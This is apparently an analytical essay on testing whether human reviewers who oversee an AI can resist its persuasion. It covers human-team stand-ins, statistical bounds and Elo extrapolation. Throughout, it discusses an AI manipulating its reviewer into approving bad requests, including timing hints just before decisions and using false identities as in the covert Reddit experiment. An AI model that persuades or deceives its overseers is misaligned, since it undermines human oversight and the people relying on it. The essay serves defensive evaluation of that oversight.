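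Persuaders can't prove to each other that one draft is more convincing than another, but some of their tasks resemble Laughlin's problems. Examples include checking whether a claim contradicts an earlier message and finding a rule that seems to permit the request. A team of three might do these tasks better than its best member would alone, and someone else could write the message.

### Preparing the text in advance

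Writing its answers the week before would probably help a human team most, but the study ruled this out with its bans on pasting and on typing while waiting.

Suppose a team expects 30 common objections on each of the ten issues and writes a 300-word answer to each. Those 90,000 words would take about 44 hours to write at the debaters' chat speed. Six debaters with eight hours of paid preparation each would have 48 hours, enough for the writing but almost no research. During the chat, one person could find the closest prepared answer while another adapted the opening to what the target had just written. They might reply in 20 seconds instead of 95, and send as much text as the AI.

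Being able to type while waiting might also improve the ideas. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx hypothesised that a delay between having an idea and expressing it interferes with thinking of the next one, and tested this by simulating the delays for individuals at computer terminals. If the same thing happens in persuasion, the typing rule may have kept debaters from thinking of some arguments, as well as slowing them down.

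The weakness of prepared answers is that the target may raise an objection nobody expected. The AI can write 294 words about an odd objection as quickly as about a common one. Someone on the team would have to type a new answer, though the other members could help with it.

### Several people making the case

A team could also present itself as several people. In experiments in the 1980s, Harkins and Petty found that three strong arguments were more persuasive when three speakers gave one each than when one speaker gave all three. Each new speaker seemed to make people think afresh. The same attention made weak arguments less persuasive, so this would be a poor tactic for a request supported only by weak arguments.

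The speakers also had to seem independent, and the advantage largely disappeared when people learned that they had worked together as a committee. This may be why a visible team can gain little from its numbers and still face the distrust that teams meet in negotiations. Five separate messages from apparently unconnected colleagues might work much better on our reviewer than one message with five signatures.

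An AI with several accounts could use this tactic too. But if the test gives the AI only one text box and lets the humans appear as five people, the humans may get an advantage unrelated to skill.

### How much of the gap might close?

The AI's persuasive effect was 4.2 pp larger at its full length and speed than at human length and speed. If length accounts for all of that difference, a well-organised team of eight coached debaters might gain nearly as much by writing in parallel, and so match the AI. If speed accounts for all of it, the team would gain almost nothing. A rough estimate halfway between is 2 pp. Letting the best debater lead might add another 1 pp, if the team could tell who that was, for a total of 3 pp out of the 4.1 pp it needs.

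A team with prepared text should do better, because it could match the AI's length and make up most of the difference in speed. A tie seems quite possible, at least on familiar subjects where the team can predict the objections. Both estimates assume that extra text helps human persuaders as much as it helped the AI, which hasn't been tested. Paragraphs written by several people and joined in a hurry may be less convincing than the same number of words from one writer.

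### The missing experiment

Researchers could test these estimates with the existing chat platform and a few changes to the rules. They would randomly assign targets to an unrelated chat or to one of six kinds of persuader:

| Condition | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Solo expert | One coached debater types alone |
| Nominal group | Eight coached debaters each talk to their own targets, and the researchers pool the results |
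| Live team | Eight coached debaters write together under one name, with nothing prepared |
| Prepared team | The same, but with text they wrote in advance and permission to paste it |
| Constrained AI | An AI limited to human length and speed |
| Full AI | The same AI without those limits |

The researchers should use half of the nominal group's conversations to identify its best member and the other half to score that person, so that a lucky streak doesn't inflate the score. They should also record words, claims and delays in every condition, and check that the prepared team didn't use AI to write its material.

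An evaluation would need between 900 and 1,600 conversations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 percentage points. With 1,250 conversations of 14 minutes each, the live condition alone would take a team of eight about 2,300 person-hours and cost about £70,000 at the £30 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their debaters. It would be best to spread the work over several teams, and the original 56 debaters would make seven such teams.

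The results could favour any of the main views about human stand-ins:

- If the prepared team tied with the full AI, people could reasonably stand in for that AI in similar conversations. The result would also help those who think the AI's lead comes mostly from fast typing.
- If the live team beat the average solo expert but not the best member of the nominal group, the company should hire one excellent persuader and save the other seven salaries.
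- If both teams did no better than the constrained AI, human teams would understate even today's threat, and the company should test with an AI.
- If the full AI beat a prepared team that matched its length, claims and delay, then it would have some advantage that extra hands don't supply. This would be the best evidence for those who think that people can't imitate a stronger persuader.

Before paying for any teams, the researchers could test another version of the AI that writes 294 words but waits 95 seconds to send them. If it persuaded people about 4 percentage points more than the constrained AI did, eight people typing at once would have a real chance of closing the gap. If it did no better, extra typists would be a waste of money, and a human team would need to prepare its answers before the conversation began.

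## Does winning in paid chat studies amount to superhuman persuasion?

A human team that tied with an AI in a chat study would have matched it only at persuading paid strangers by text. Sceptics doubt that AI's lead extends much further. If they are right, a company worried about phone calls, public campaigns or long working relationships could still use skilled people as stand-ins, because they may be at least as persuasive as the AI in those settings.

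### Forethought's estimate

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, tries to rate AI's overall ability to influence people, which includes lying, building relationships, holding the attention of crowds and inventing new religions, as well as winning arguments. Linch's best guess in October 2026 was that AI is somewhere between the median human and the median professional, such as an ordinary salesperson making sales.

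That seems low for systems that beat world champion debaters. Linch accepts those results and suspects that experiments understate what the models can do, because practical and ethical constraints stop researchers from getting the most out of them. But Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have changed the world. In a later essay, Linch adds that people in persuasion-heavy jobs have taken up AI at about the normal rate for office work. Programmers took it up much faster, and salespeople presumably would have too if AI could do most of their job as well as they can.

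Linch describes the estimate as a best guess with moderate uncertainty. It also averages over very different abilities. An AI that is very bad at founding religions would score badly on this measure, even if it could talk our reviewer into almost anything by text. The estimate counts against calling today's AI superhuman at persuasion in general, but it is weak evidence about how well the reviewer would resist persuasion.

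### Getting people to listen

Tadepalli gives the most detailed evidence that AI persuasion has had little effect, drawing on politics and social media. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

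I would not put much weight on this, because AI's lead over people is in conversation, and an advertisement can't answer objections. Polls also go wrong for many reasons, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a real one-point effect.

Tadepalli's figures on campaign chatbots are more relevant. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it texted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 10,000 voters, that would be 170 replies and between 17 and 34 long conversations. Covert propaganda has done no better. In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Many operations had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because nobody else would. (These are only the operations that OpenAI caught, and it may have missed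 better ones.)

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are listening. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), researchers advertised a political chatbot on Meta. The advertisement reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations. If the chatbot had won over one in ten of the people it talked to, it would have gained about seven supporters.

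But human persuaders have to find listeners too, and people often turn canvassers away. The same researchers estimated that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $74 per vote, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for human persuasion. They assumed that the chatbot would work as well on the public as it had on survey participants, which may be too optimistic. Still, limited reach explains why AI has not swung elections, and it doesn't show that people are better at persuasion.

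Tadepalli also suspects that people who volunteer for these experiments don't hold their views very strongly. The results give this only partial support. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could leave after two turns and keep their fixed fee, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. People who would never sign up for such a conversation might still respond differently.

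### A covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers in Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not signed up for a study. They had GPT-4o write comments for several anonymous accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They did not tell the forum's users about the experiment.

According to Linch, the accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of real users did. In OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, which relied on raters, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile. On a bell curve, those ranks are about 2.1 and 0.8 standard deviations above average. The two tests measured different things, since a rater can score an argument highly without changing their mind, but the gap suggests that laboratory tests can understate how persuasive a model is in a live discussion.

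The accounts also used false identities. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and another as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The users had not agreed to take part, and any user persuaded by the victim's testimony had believed a made-up story. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. Linch calls it unethical but also finds it more realistic, because an AI that wanted to do harm would not ask for consent or tell the truth.

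The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence of superhuman persuasion. The targets were unpaid, but they had asked strangers to challenge them, so they were even more willing to listen than most survey participants. The AI was compared with ordinary forum users, who write for fun and choose which posts to answer, so they may have faced more or less stubborn people than the AI did. The AI's false identities also make its skill hard to judge, because a human who pretended to be a trauma counsellor might have done better too. Even if the reported figures are right, about one user in fifty was more persuasive than the AI.

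If a company's test requires its five persuaders to write under their real names and job titles, they can't use one of the simplest forms of deception available to an AI. The company could let them invent colleagues and credentials if the reviewer consents in advance.

### Trust, voices and costly requests

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that text messages between friends can be unusually effective. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) mention an earlier study of text messages to late borrowers. Only messages that named the bank manager who had previously dealt with the borrower improved repayment.

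An AI may be able to build that sort of trust itself. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied scams in which criminals befriend or court someone by text before asking for money. In their experiment, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners for a week. The researchers told them that both partners were human, but one was an AI. Participants trusted the AI more and did what it asked 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human partners. With so few participants, the true difference could be much smaller, and a week is short compared with the months a reviewer might spend working with an AI. But the result doesn't support the idea that people are naturally better than AIs at building relationships by text.

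Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam organisations and found that many of these organisations already use AI widely. Tadepalli's search of elections and social media would have missed this. Scammers have obvious reasons to adopt whatever works and not to publish the results.

Humans outperformed AI over the telephone in Choi and colleagues' study of a Chinese lender that used both to chase late payments. The lender randomly assigned some borrowers to AI callers for the first five days and others to human callers throughout. By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money. In the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise the AI to pay, and those who did were more likely to break that promise. Once people took over the AI's cases, the gap in money collected fell to 0.8 points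 by day 30, but it hardly shrank over the next 11 months.

The AI callers date from about 2021, so a current model would probably hold a much better conversation. But that might not solve the problem with promises, because borrowers may feel less obliged to keep their word to a machine. Choi and colleagues also describe a 2019 study by Luo and others in which AI callers sold an attractive loan offer as effectively as proficient salespeople, but their success rate fell by 80% when they began by saying they were AI.

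The evidence suggests that knowing he is dealing with an AI does not make our reviewer harder to persuade in text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

People also may not regain the lead just because the target can see them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, and another in which skilled, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. In 71% of the human conversations in their own experiments, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, listening or the other person's values than on facts. The AI still outperformed these persuaders by 6.0 percentage points. None of this evidence comes from face-to-face meetings.

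The debt-collection study is also the best evidence here about requests that cost the target something. Its result conflicts with that of the donation experiment, in which AI raised more than professional fundraisers. The stakes were higher in the debt-collection study, which involved people's own debts rather than a £1 bonus, but it also used older AI and telephone calls instead of text, so the comparison can't show that the stakes caused the different results.

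Opinion studies may be a poor guide to high-stakes decisions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between how well different approaches changed opinions and how well they changed behaviour. In one of its experiments, the more people said they had learned, the more their opinions moved (a correlation of 0.85), but how much they said they had learned did not predict what they did (−0.16). A company should therefore test AI persuaders with several sets of instructions, because the fact-heavy approach that beat the debaters may not be the one that gets a request approved.

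### When the target has to listen

The obvious reply to Tadepalli and Simon is that the reviewer can't ignore the AI, because reading its messages is his job. An AI that writes to its reviewer every morning doesn't have the access problem of a campaign chatbot that gets a reply from 1.7% of voters, and it has months to learn what he cares about and earn his trust. On this view, the lack of visible effects in elections is evidence of how people use AI and whom it can reach, but very weak evidence of what it could do to someone who has to read everything it writes.

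*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of this reply. The researchers built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some people got a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest kept the ordinary version. At the end, some of those who had kept it had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

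The single open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of hints moved them by 0.034. If they had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by about 21 percentage points. The hints would have shifted it by about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

Some people never saw the argument, even though they used the chatbot every week, but this doesn't explain most of the difference. Four in ten never saw the chatbot mention basic income, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The secret instructions raised the share of people who saw the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people who saw the argument because of those instructions, which is still only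 a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Missed messages therefore account for a factor of about two, and something else accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

The most likely explanation is that the chatbot said so little. A typical conversation with a hint contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. More hints didn't seem to help. People whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings saw its argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. Some users also noticed the hints, and they rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

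These results suggest that an AI may not get very far if it tries to wear down the reviewer's respect for the rules through occasional remarks. They are more worrying when the AI asks him to approve something, because the request is already the subject of the conversation and the AI can argue for as long as he keeps reading. That is much closer to the open conversation, which worked well on people who knew they were talking to a chatbot.

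The reassuring results also need some caution, because Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be restrained and studied political opinions. A reviewer may have no settled view on whether a technical check matters, and so may be easier to persuade. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for hints within a day of the final survey, the hints had an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations, roughly three times the overall figure. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this difference as causal, because those people differed in how they used the chatbot. But if timing does matter, an AI that knows when a reviewer will decide could hold its remarks until shortly before then.

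### Matching the stand-in to the channel

A company should therefore begin with how its AI could actually reach the reviewer, and choose the strongest persuader available for that channel.

| Channel | Stronger stand-in on current evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One written conversation | AI | Strong: thousands of conversations against expert humans |
| Written bargaining over a price | AI | Moderate: one negotiation exercise with trained students |
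| Written bargaining over several issues | No clear winner | Moderate: a similar exercise with trained students |
| Daily messages for about a week | AI | Weak: 22 participants |
| Telephone calls | Skilled people | Good for AI callers of about 2021, weak for current ones |
| Meetings in person | People, because an AI can't attend | No direct comparison |
| Months of working together | Unknown | No direct comparison |
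| A decision that could cost the reviewer his job | Unknown | No direct comparison |

For telephone calls, the evidence favours skilled people, but it doesn't show that they need to work as a team. The lender did use something like a relay, giving most unresolved cases to a different caller each day. A company could copy that by having the five persuaders take turns and pass on what they learned. It should also try a current voice model, because the human advantage may have disappeared since 2021.

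Meetings in person matter only if the AI could arrange for someone to attend on its behalf. The company worries more about months of working together, which a newly installed AI can't imitate any better than five visitors can. But the company could let its own AI do honest work with the reviewer for several months, then have the human team write a few bad requests in the AI's name. The team would start with whatever trust the AI had earned, and the reviewer would have no obvious reason to treat those requests differently from the hundreds of messages before them. The company could then send comparable requests written by an AI persuader through the same account and compare how often he approves each kind.

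## How to read a test that used a human team

Suppose the reviewer refuses every bad request the human team sends him. The company would like to use this result to estimate a number, such as the highest success rate a persuader could plausibly have against him. It can do that fairly precisely for persuaders like those it tested, but only roughly, if at all, for a stronger AI.

### When nobody succeeds

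If a persuader's true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the harder it becomes to believe in an unbroken run of failures. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of such a run falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 failures the bound is about 14%, and after 100 it is about 3%. To get it below 1%, the company would need 299 attempts without a success. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the formula for small medical trials in which no patient has had a side effect, and warns against concluding that the treatment is harmless. The reviewer's perfect record needs the same caution, because if he wrongly approves one bad request in ten, he still has a 12% chance of refusing 20 in a row.

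The most common kind of error bar, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) either side of the observed rate p, doesn't work here because its width is zero when nobody succeeds. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, showed that such error bars are usually too narrow in small AI tests, even when some attempts succeed. One alternative they recommend is a Bayesian interval. If the company starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, its 95% upper bound after 20 failures is 13.3%, close to the 13.9% from the earlier formula.

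The 95% confidence level is also a choice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter threshold for new causal claims, equivalent to 99.5% confidence, at which 20 failures give a bound of 23%. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ordinary threshold because a strict one makes a real danger easier to miss. Both positions make sense for the company, which should require high confidence before calling the reviewer safe and less before deciding that a persuader has had some effect on him.

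The company also has to decide what counts as an attempt, because its results can't be compared with those of a company that counts differently. Suppose the team may send each request in ten versions, and the company records a success if the reviewer approves any of them. If each version has an independent 5% chance of approval, the team will win about 40% of its requests, compared with 5% if it could send only one version. Stanford AIMS Lab gives an extreme case from attacks on AI models, in which a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success after 392 tries.

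The requests need checking as well. Stanford AIMS Lab describes research that found harmless prompts in test sets labelled as harmful. If 4 of the company's 20 "bad" requests were harmless, the team made only 16 real attempts, and the bound rises from 14% to 17%.

### A hundred attempts that count as twenty

Suppose five teams make 20 attempts each, and all 100 fail. The bound would be 3% if the attempts were independent, but attempts by the same team have a lot in common. One team may use the same tactic every time, or have the same weak writer draft every message.

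Statisticians measure this similarity with the intracluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two attempts by one team are no more alike than attempts by different teams, and 1 if all of a team's attempts have the same result. With m attempts per team, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would carry about as much information. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect for the five teams is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so their 100 attempts are equivalent to about 21 independent ones. The bound rises back to about 13%, close to the bound from a single run of 20 independent attempts.

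| How the 100 attempts are divided | Design effect | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 team, 100 attempts | 20.8 | 5 | 46% |
| 5 teams, 20 attempts each | 4.8 | 21 | 13% |
| 20 teams, 5 attempts each | 1.8 | 56 | 5% |
| 100 teams, 1 attempt each | 1 | 100 | 3% |

The value of ρ here is assumed, and it can't be estimated from a test in which every attempt fails. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intracluster correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, though the range is very wide, so 0.2 is fairly cautious. The company could estimate ρ better by running a pilot with easier requests, where some attempts succeed.

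The correction is also only a rule of thumb. If the teams' true success rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for rates that vary between groups, the bound for the five teams is about 8%, which is below 13% but still well above 3%.

The same problem affects ordinary AI benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

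Reviewers are clusters too, because a hundred attempts on one reviewer provide a lot of information about him but little about his colleagues. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes an AI's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of questions like them. The second has a wider margin of error, because a different selection of questions could have given a different result. The company usually needs the second kind of estimate, since future requests will differ from the 20 it tested.

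This affects how the company should spend its money. Suppose it has 20 persuaders and ρ is 0.2. Four teams of five, making 25 attempts each, would give a bound of about 16%. The same people working alone, making five attempts each, would give a bound of about 5%. The 5% bound would apply to individuals and not to teams, but teams often do no better than their best member, so the company may prefer to test individuals.

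### More attempts by the wrong persuader

All these bounds apply only to persuaders like the ones in the test. Suppose the human teams' true success rate is 2%, and the AI the company is worried about would succeed 15% of the time. The company's estimate of the human rate will typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points with 100 independent attempts, and by about 0.14 points with 10,000. In both cases, the estimate will be about 13 points below the AI's rate.

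More attempts would shrink the 1.4 points of sampling error but not the 13-point validity gap, which is the difference between what the company measured and what it wants to know. A bigger test can even be more misleading, because its narrower error bars make the wrong answer look more certain.

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, examined a 2021 survey run through Facebook that drew about 250,000 responses a week. Adjusting for bias reduced the survey's effective sample size that April to fewer than 10, according to Harvard University's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). A poll of about 1,000 carefully chosen people came close to the official vaccination count.

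In the example, eight attempts by the AI itself would let the company estimate the AI's success rate about as accurately as a million attempts by the human teams. The company can't run those eight attempts if the AI doesn't exist, but the comparison shows how little it gains by running the human test a thousand times more.

The pollsters could measure their error against the government's count of vaccinations, but the company can't do the same because nobody has a count of what a future persuader would achieve. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) faces the same problem with properties such as an AI's awareness of its situation. It judges evidence by starting from the exact claim, but leaves out one standard check, agreement with an established measure of the same thing, because no such measure exists.

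Some of the gap comes from which tactics the persuaders tried. Suppose that 100 attempts all failed, and that 80 relied on technical detail, 20 on false urgency, and none on offering the reviewer something he wanted. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 4% for technical detail and 14% for false urgency. It is 100% for offers, because nobody tested them.

To avoid this, the company can list the tactics before the test and set a minimum number of attempts for each. It also has to choose between breadth and depth. Stanford AIMS Lab compares 50 testers who each spend an hour on a wide range of attacks with 5 experts who each spend ten hours on one kind. The 50 will cover more attacks, but the experts will produce harder tests. A company that knows little about its reviewers' weaknesses should probably start with the 50, then have experts work on the attacks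 that looked promising.

### Extrapolating to a stronger persuader

The company could also try to estimate what a stronger persuader would do from what the team did. The best-known method comes from chess. In the Elo system, each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often each will win. If the persuader's rating is P and the reviewer's is R, the persuader's chance of success is

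1 / (1 + 10^((R − P)/400))

Equal ratings give the persuader a 50% chance of success. Each extra 400 points multiplies the persuader's odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. A team that succeeds 20% of the time has odds of 0.25, so a persuader rated 400 points higher would have odds of 2.5, or a 71% chance of success.

| Advantage over the human team | Success rate if the team's is 20% | Success rate if the team's is 14% |
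|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 14% |
| 100 points | 31% | 22% |
| 200 points | 44% | 34% |
| 400 points | 71% | 62% |

The last column is for a team that failed all 20 attempts. The formula can't start from a success rate of zero, because ten times zero is zero, so the company has to start from the upper bound on the team's success rate. Even 20 failures in 20 attempts are therefore compatible with a 62% success rate for a persuader 400 points stronger.

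Extrapolation also increases sampling error. If the 20% came from 4 successes in 20 attempts, the team's true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 42%. For the persuader 400 points stronger, that range becomes 47% to 88%.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to AI systems. Language models played four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer, including a debate before a judge and a party game about finding the liar. Nearly every model played both sides against the others. The researchers then fitted two ratings for each model to the results, one as overseer and one as adversary.

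They then compared those ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They expected game ratings to stay flat below the minimum ability needed to play, then rise in proportion to ability, and finally flatten again because nobody can improve on perfect play. For each game, they used a statistical test to choose how many of these three parts the data could support.

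How much better an AI would do than the team depends heavily on the slope of the rising part. More capable models were better liars in the party game, but in the debates they were better judges and no better as debaters. An AI 200 points ahead of the team in general ability might be 100 points ahead at persuading the reviewer if the slope is 0.5, or 400 points ahead if it is 2. Those leads would raise a 20% success rate to 31% and 71% respectively, while a slope of zero would leave it at 20%.

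The models in the study had general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, a range of 274 points. A 400-point extrapolation goes well outside that range, where the line could bend either way. It could flatten if the reviewer approves only requests with a signature that no persuader can forge. It could turn upwards if some tactic requires more ability than any human team has. In that case the teams' results will look flat, and a company that extends the flat line will miss the rise.

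Using a single rating also means assuming that stronger persuaders do better at everything by about the same amount. An AI that finds one new tactic could be 50 points ahead of the team with most reviewers and 500 points ahead with reviewers the tactic works on. Engels and colleagues also count it as a weakness that their models were instructed to deceive. A model trained to deceive might behave differently.

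Nobody knows how many points ahead a future persuader will be, so I would use the formula in reverse. Suppose the company could tolerate a 5% success rate and measured 1% with its human team. By the formula, a persuader about 290 points stronger would reach 5%. The company can then ask whether an advantage that large is plausible, which is easier to discuss than a forecast.

### Calibrating against current AI

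A company can check part of this extrapolation by running human teams and current AI models on the same task. It could then measure one validity gap, between the team and today's AI, and see whether tests with the two kinds of persuader give the same results about which procedures work. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Procedure | Human team's success rate | Current AI's success rate | AI's advantage (Elo points) |
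|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer relies on memory | 30% | 45% | 110 |
| Reviewer checks the records | 12% | 18% | 80 |
| Reviewer demands details at speed | 4% | 30% | 400 |

A company that had tested only people would choose to demand details quickly, but checking the records works better against the AI. The last column shows where the human test was misleading. The AI's advantage is much larger under the demand for quick details, which depends on people being slow. No single rating therefore describes its advantage under all three procedures. The company should stop relying on quick questioning and be wary of any other procedure that depends on a human weakness.

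Agreement would be encouraging but not conclusive, since a later AI could still change the order. Establishing it also takes a fairly large test. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4% and 12%, or between 18% and 30%, the company would need nearly 200 independent attempts for each combination of procedure and persuader, or about 1,200 in all. It can save some work by giving both persuaders the same requests, as Miller recommends when comparing two AI models, because differences in difficulty between requests then largely cancel out. The two versions of each request would have to go to different reviewers.

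Both sides also need a fair chance. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, covers automated tests and leaves out red-teaming, but much of its advice applies here. It recommends statistically robust human baselines and warns that testers can badly underestimate a model if they don't work out how to get its best performance. Testers should record each change they make to the model's instructions and its effect. The company should also keep to one version of the model during a test, since an update halfway through would mix results from two different persuaders.

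Repeating the comparison with each new model shows how the gap between the models and the human team is changing. Suppose the team succeeds 20% of the time in every test, and three successive models succeed 15%, 25% and 40% of the time. On an Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success, the first model is about 60 points behind the team, the second is about 50 ahead and the third is about 170 ahead.

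Before testing the third model, the company could have extended the line through the first two models' results and predicted an advantage of about 160 points, or a 39% success rate. The measured rate was 40%, which would be a good sign for the method. Extending the line to a fourth model gives about 56%, which the company could also write down and then check. I would trust such a forecast one model ahead, but not five.

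The human team is a useful baseline even after the AI has overtaken it, because people's abilities change more slowly than AI's. If a new model's success rate falls but the same human team's rate falls just as much, the reviewers have probably become more careful, and the model may be no less persuasive than the last one. This comparison works only if the team stays motivated and doesn't learn too much about the reviewers between tests.

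### What a report should disclose

Readers can apply these checks only if the company tells them how it ran the test. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that companies often test in private and publish only a short summary with little detail about the method. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviewed recommendations from 52 studies of AI evaluation, found much more concern about poor reporting than about how testers run their tests.

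For a test with a human team, a report should give at least the following.

| Subject | What readers need to know |
|---|---|
| Selection | How many people the company considered, how it chose among them, and how persuasive they had been before |
| Incentives | What the persuaders earned for a success, and whether fooling the reviewer cost him anything |
| Practice | How many hours they rehearsed, on whom, and whether they learned what had worked |
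| Time | How long they had to prepare and to write each message, and how many days the test lasted |
| Permission to lie | Whether they could make false claims or invent identities, and what the company ruled out |
| Tools | Whether they could use prepared text, records of past conversations, or AI |
| Comparison | How the best member did alone, and how the same number of people did when they worked separately |
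| Claim | Which persuaders, reviewers, requests and channel the conclusion covers |

Readers also need the numbers of teams, reviewers and attempts, and the rule for counting a success. "No successes in 100 attempts" could mean that 100 persuaders made one attempt each, which gives a bound of 3%, or that a single team made all 100, which gives a bound of 46%. Readers need the comparison with people working alone to tell whether using a team made the test harder.

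The company should write down the claim before it sees the results. Otherwise it may be tempted to present a result about five particular teams as a result about AI. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend registering test plans in advance, and suggest that national AI institutes keep the sensitive ones in a restricted archive. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to have external validity, meaning the results carry over to real conditions.

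For the five teams that failed 100 times, "our reviewers can resist superhuman persuasion" would be far too broad. A claim that the test does support might read:

Five paid teams each made 20 attempts to get bad requests approved through written messages. They were allowed to lie and to prepare text, but all 100 attempts failed. If the outcomes of a team's attempts are moderately correlated (ρ = 0.2), the success rate of such teams is probably below 13%. The test sets no upper limit on the success rate of a more persuasive AI.

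*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends stating what further evidence would justify a broader claim. The company would have to test this year's AI on the same reviewers before extending its claim to that AI. For next year's AI, it could offer a forecast and say when it will check that forecast.
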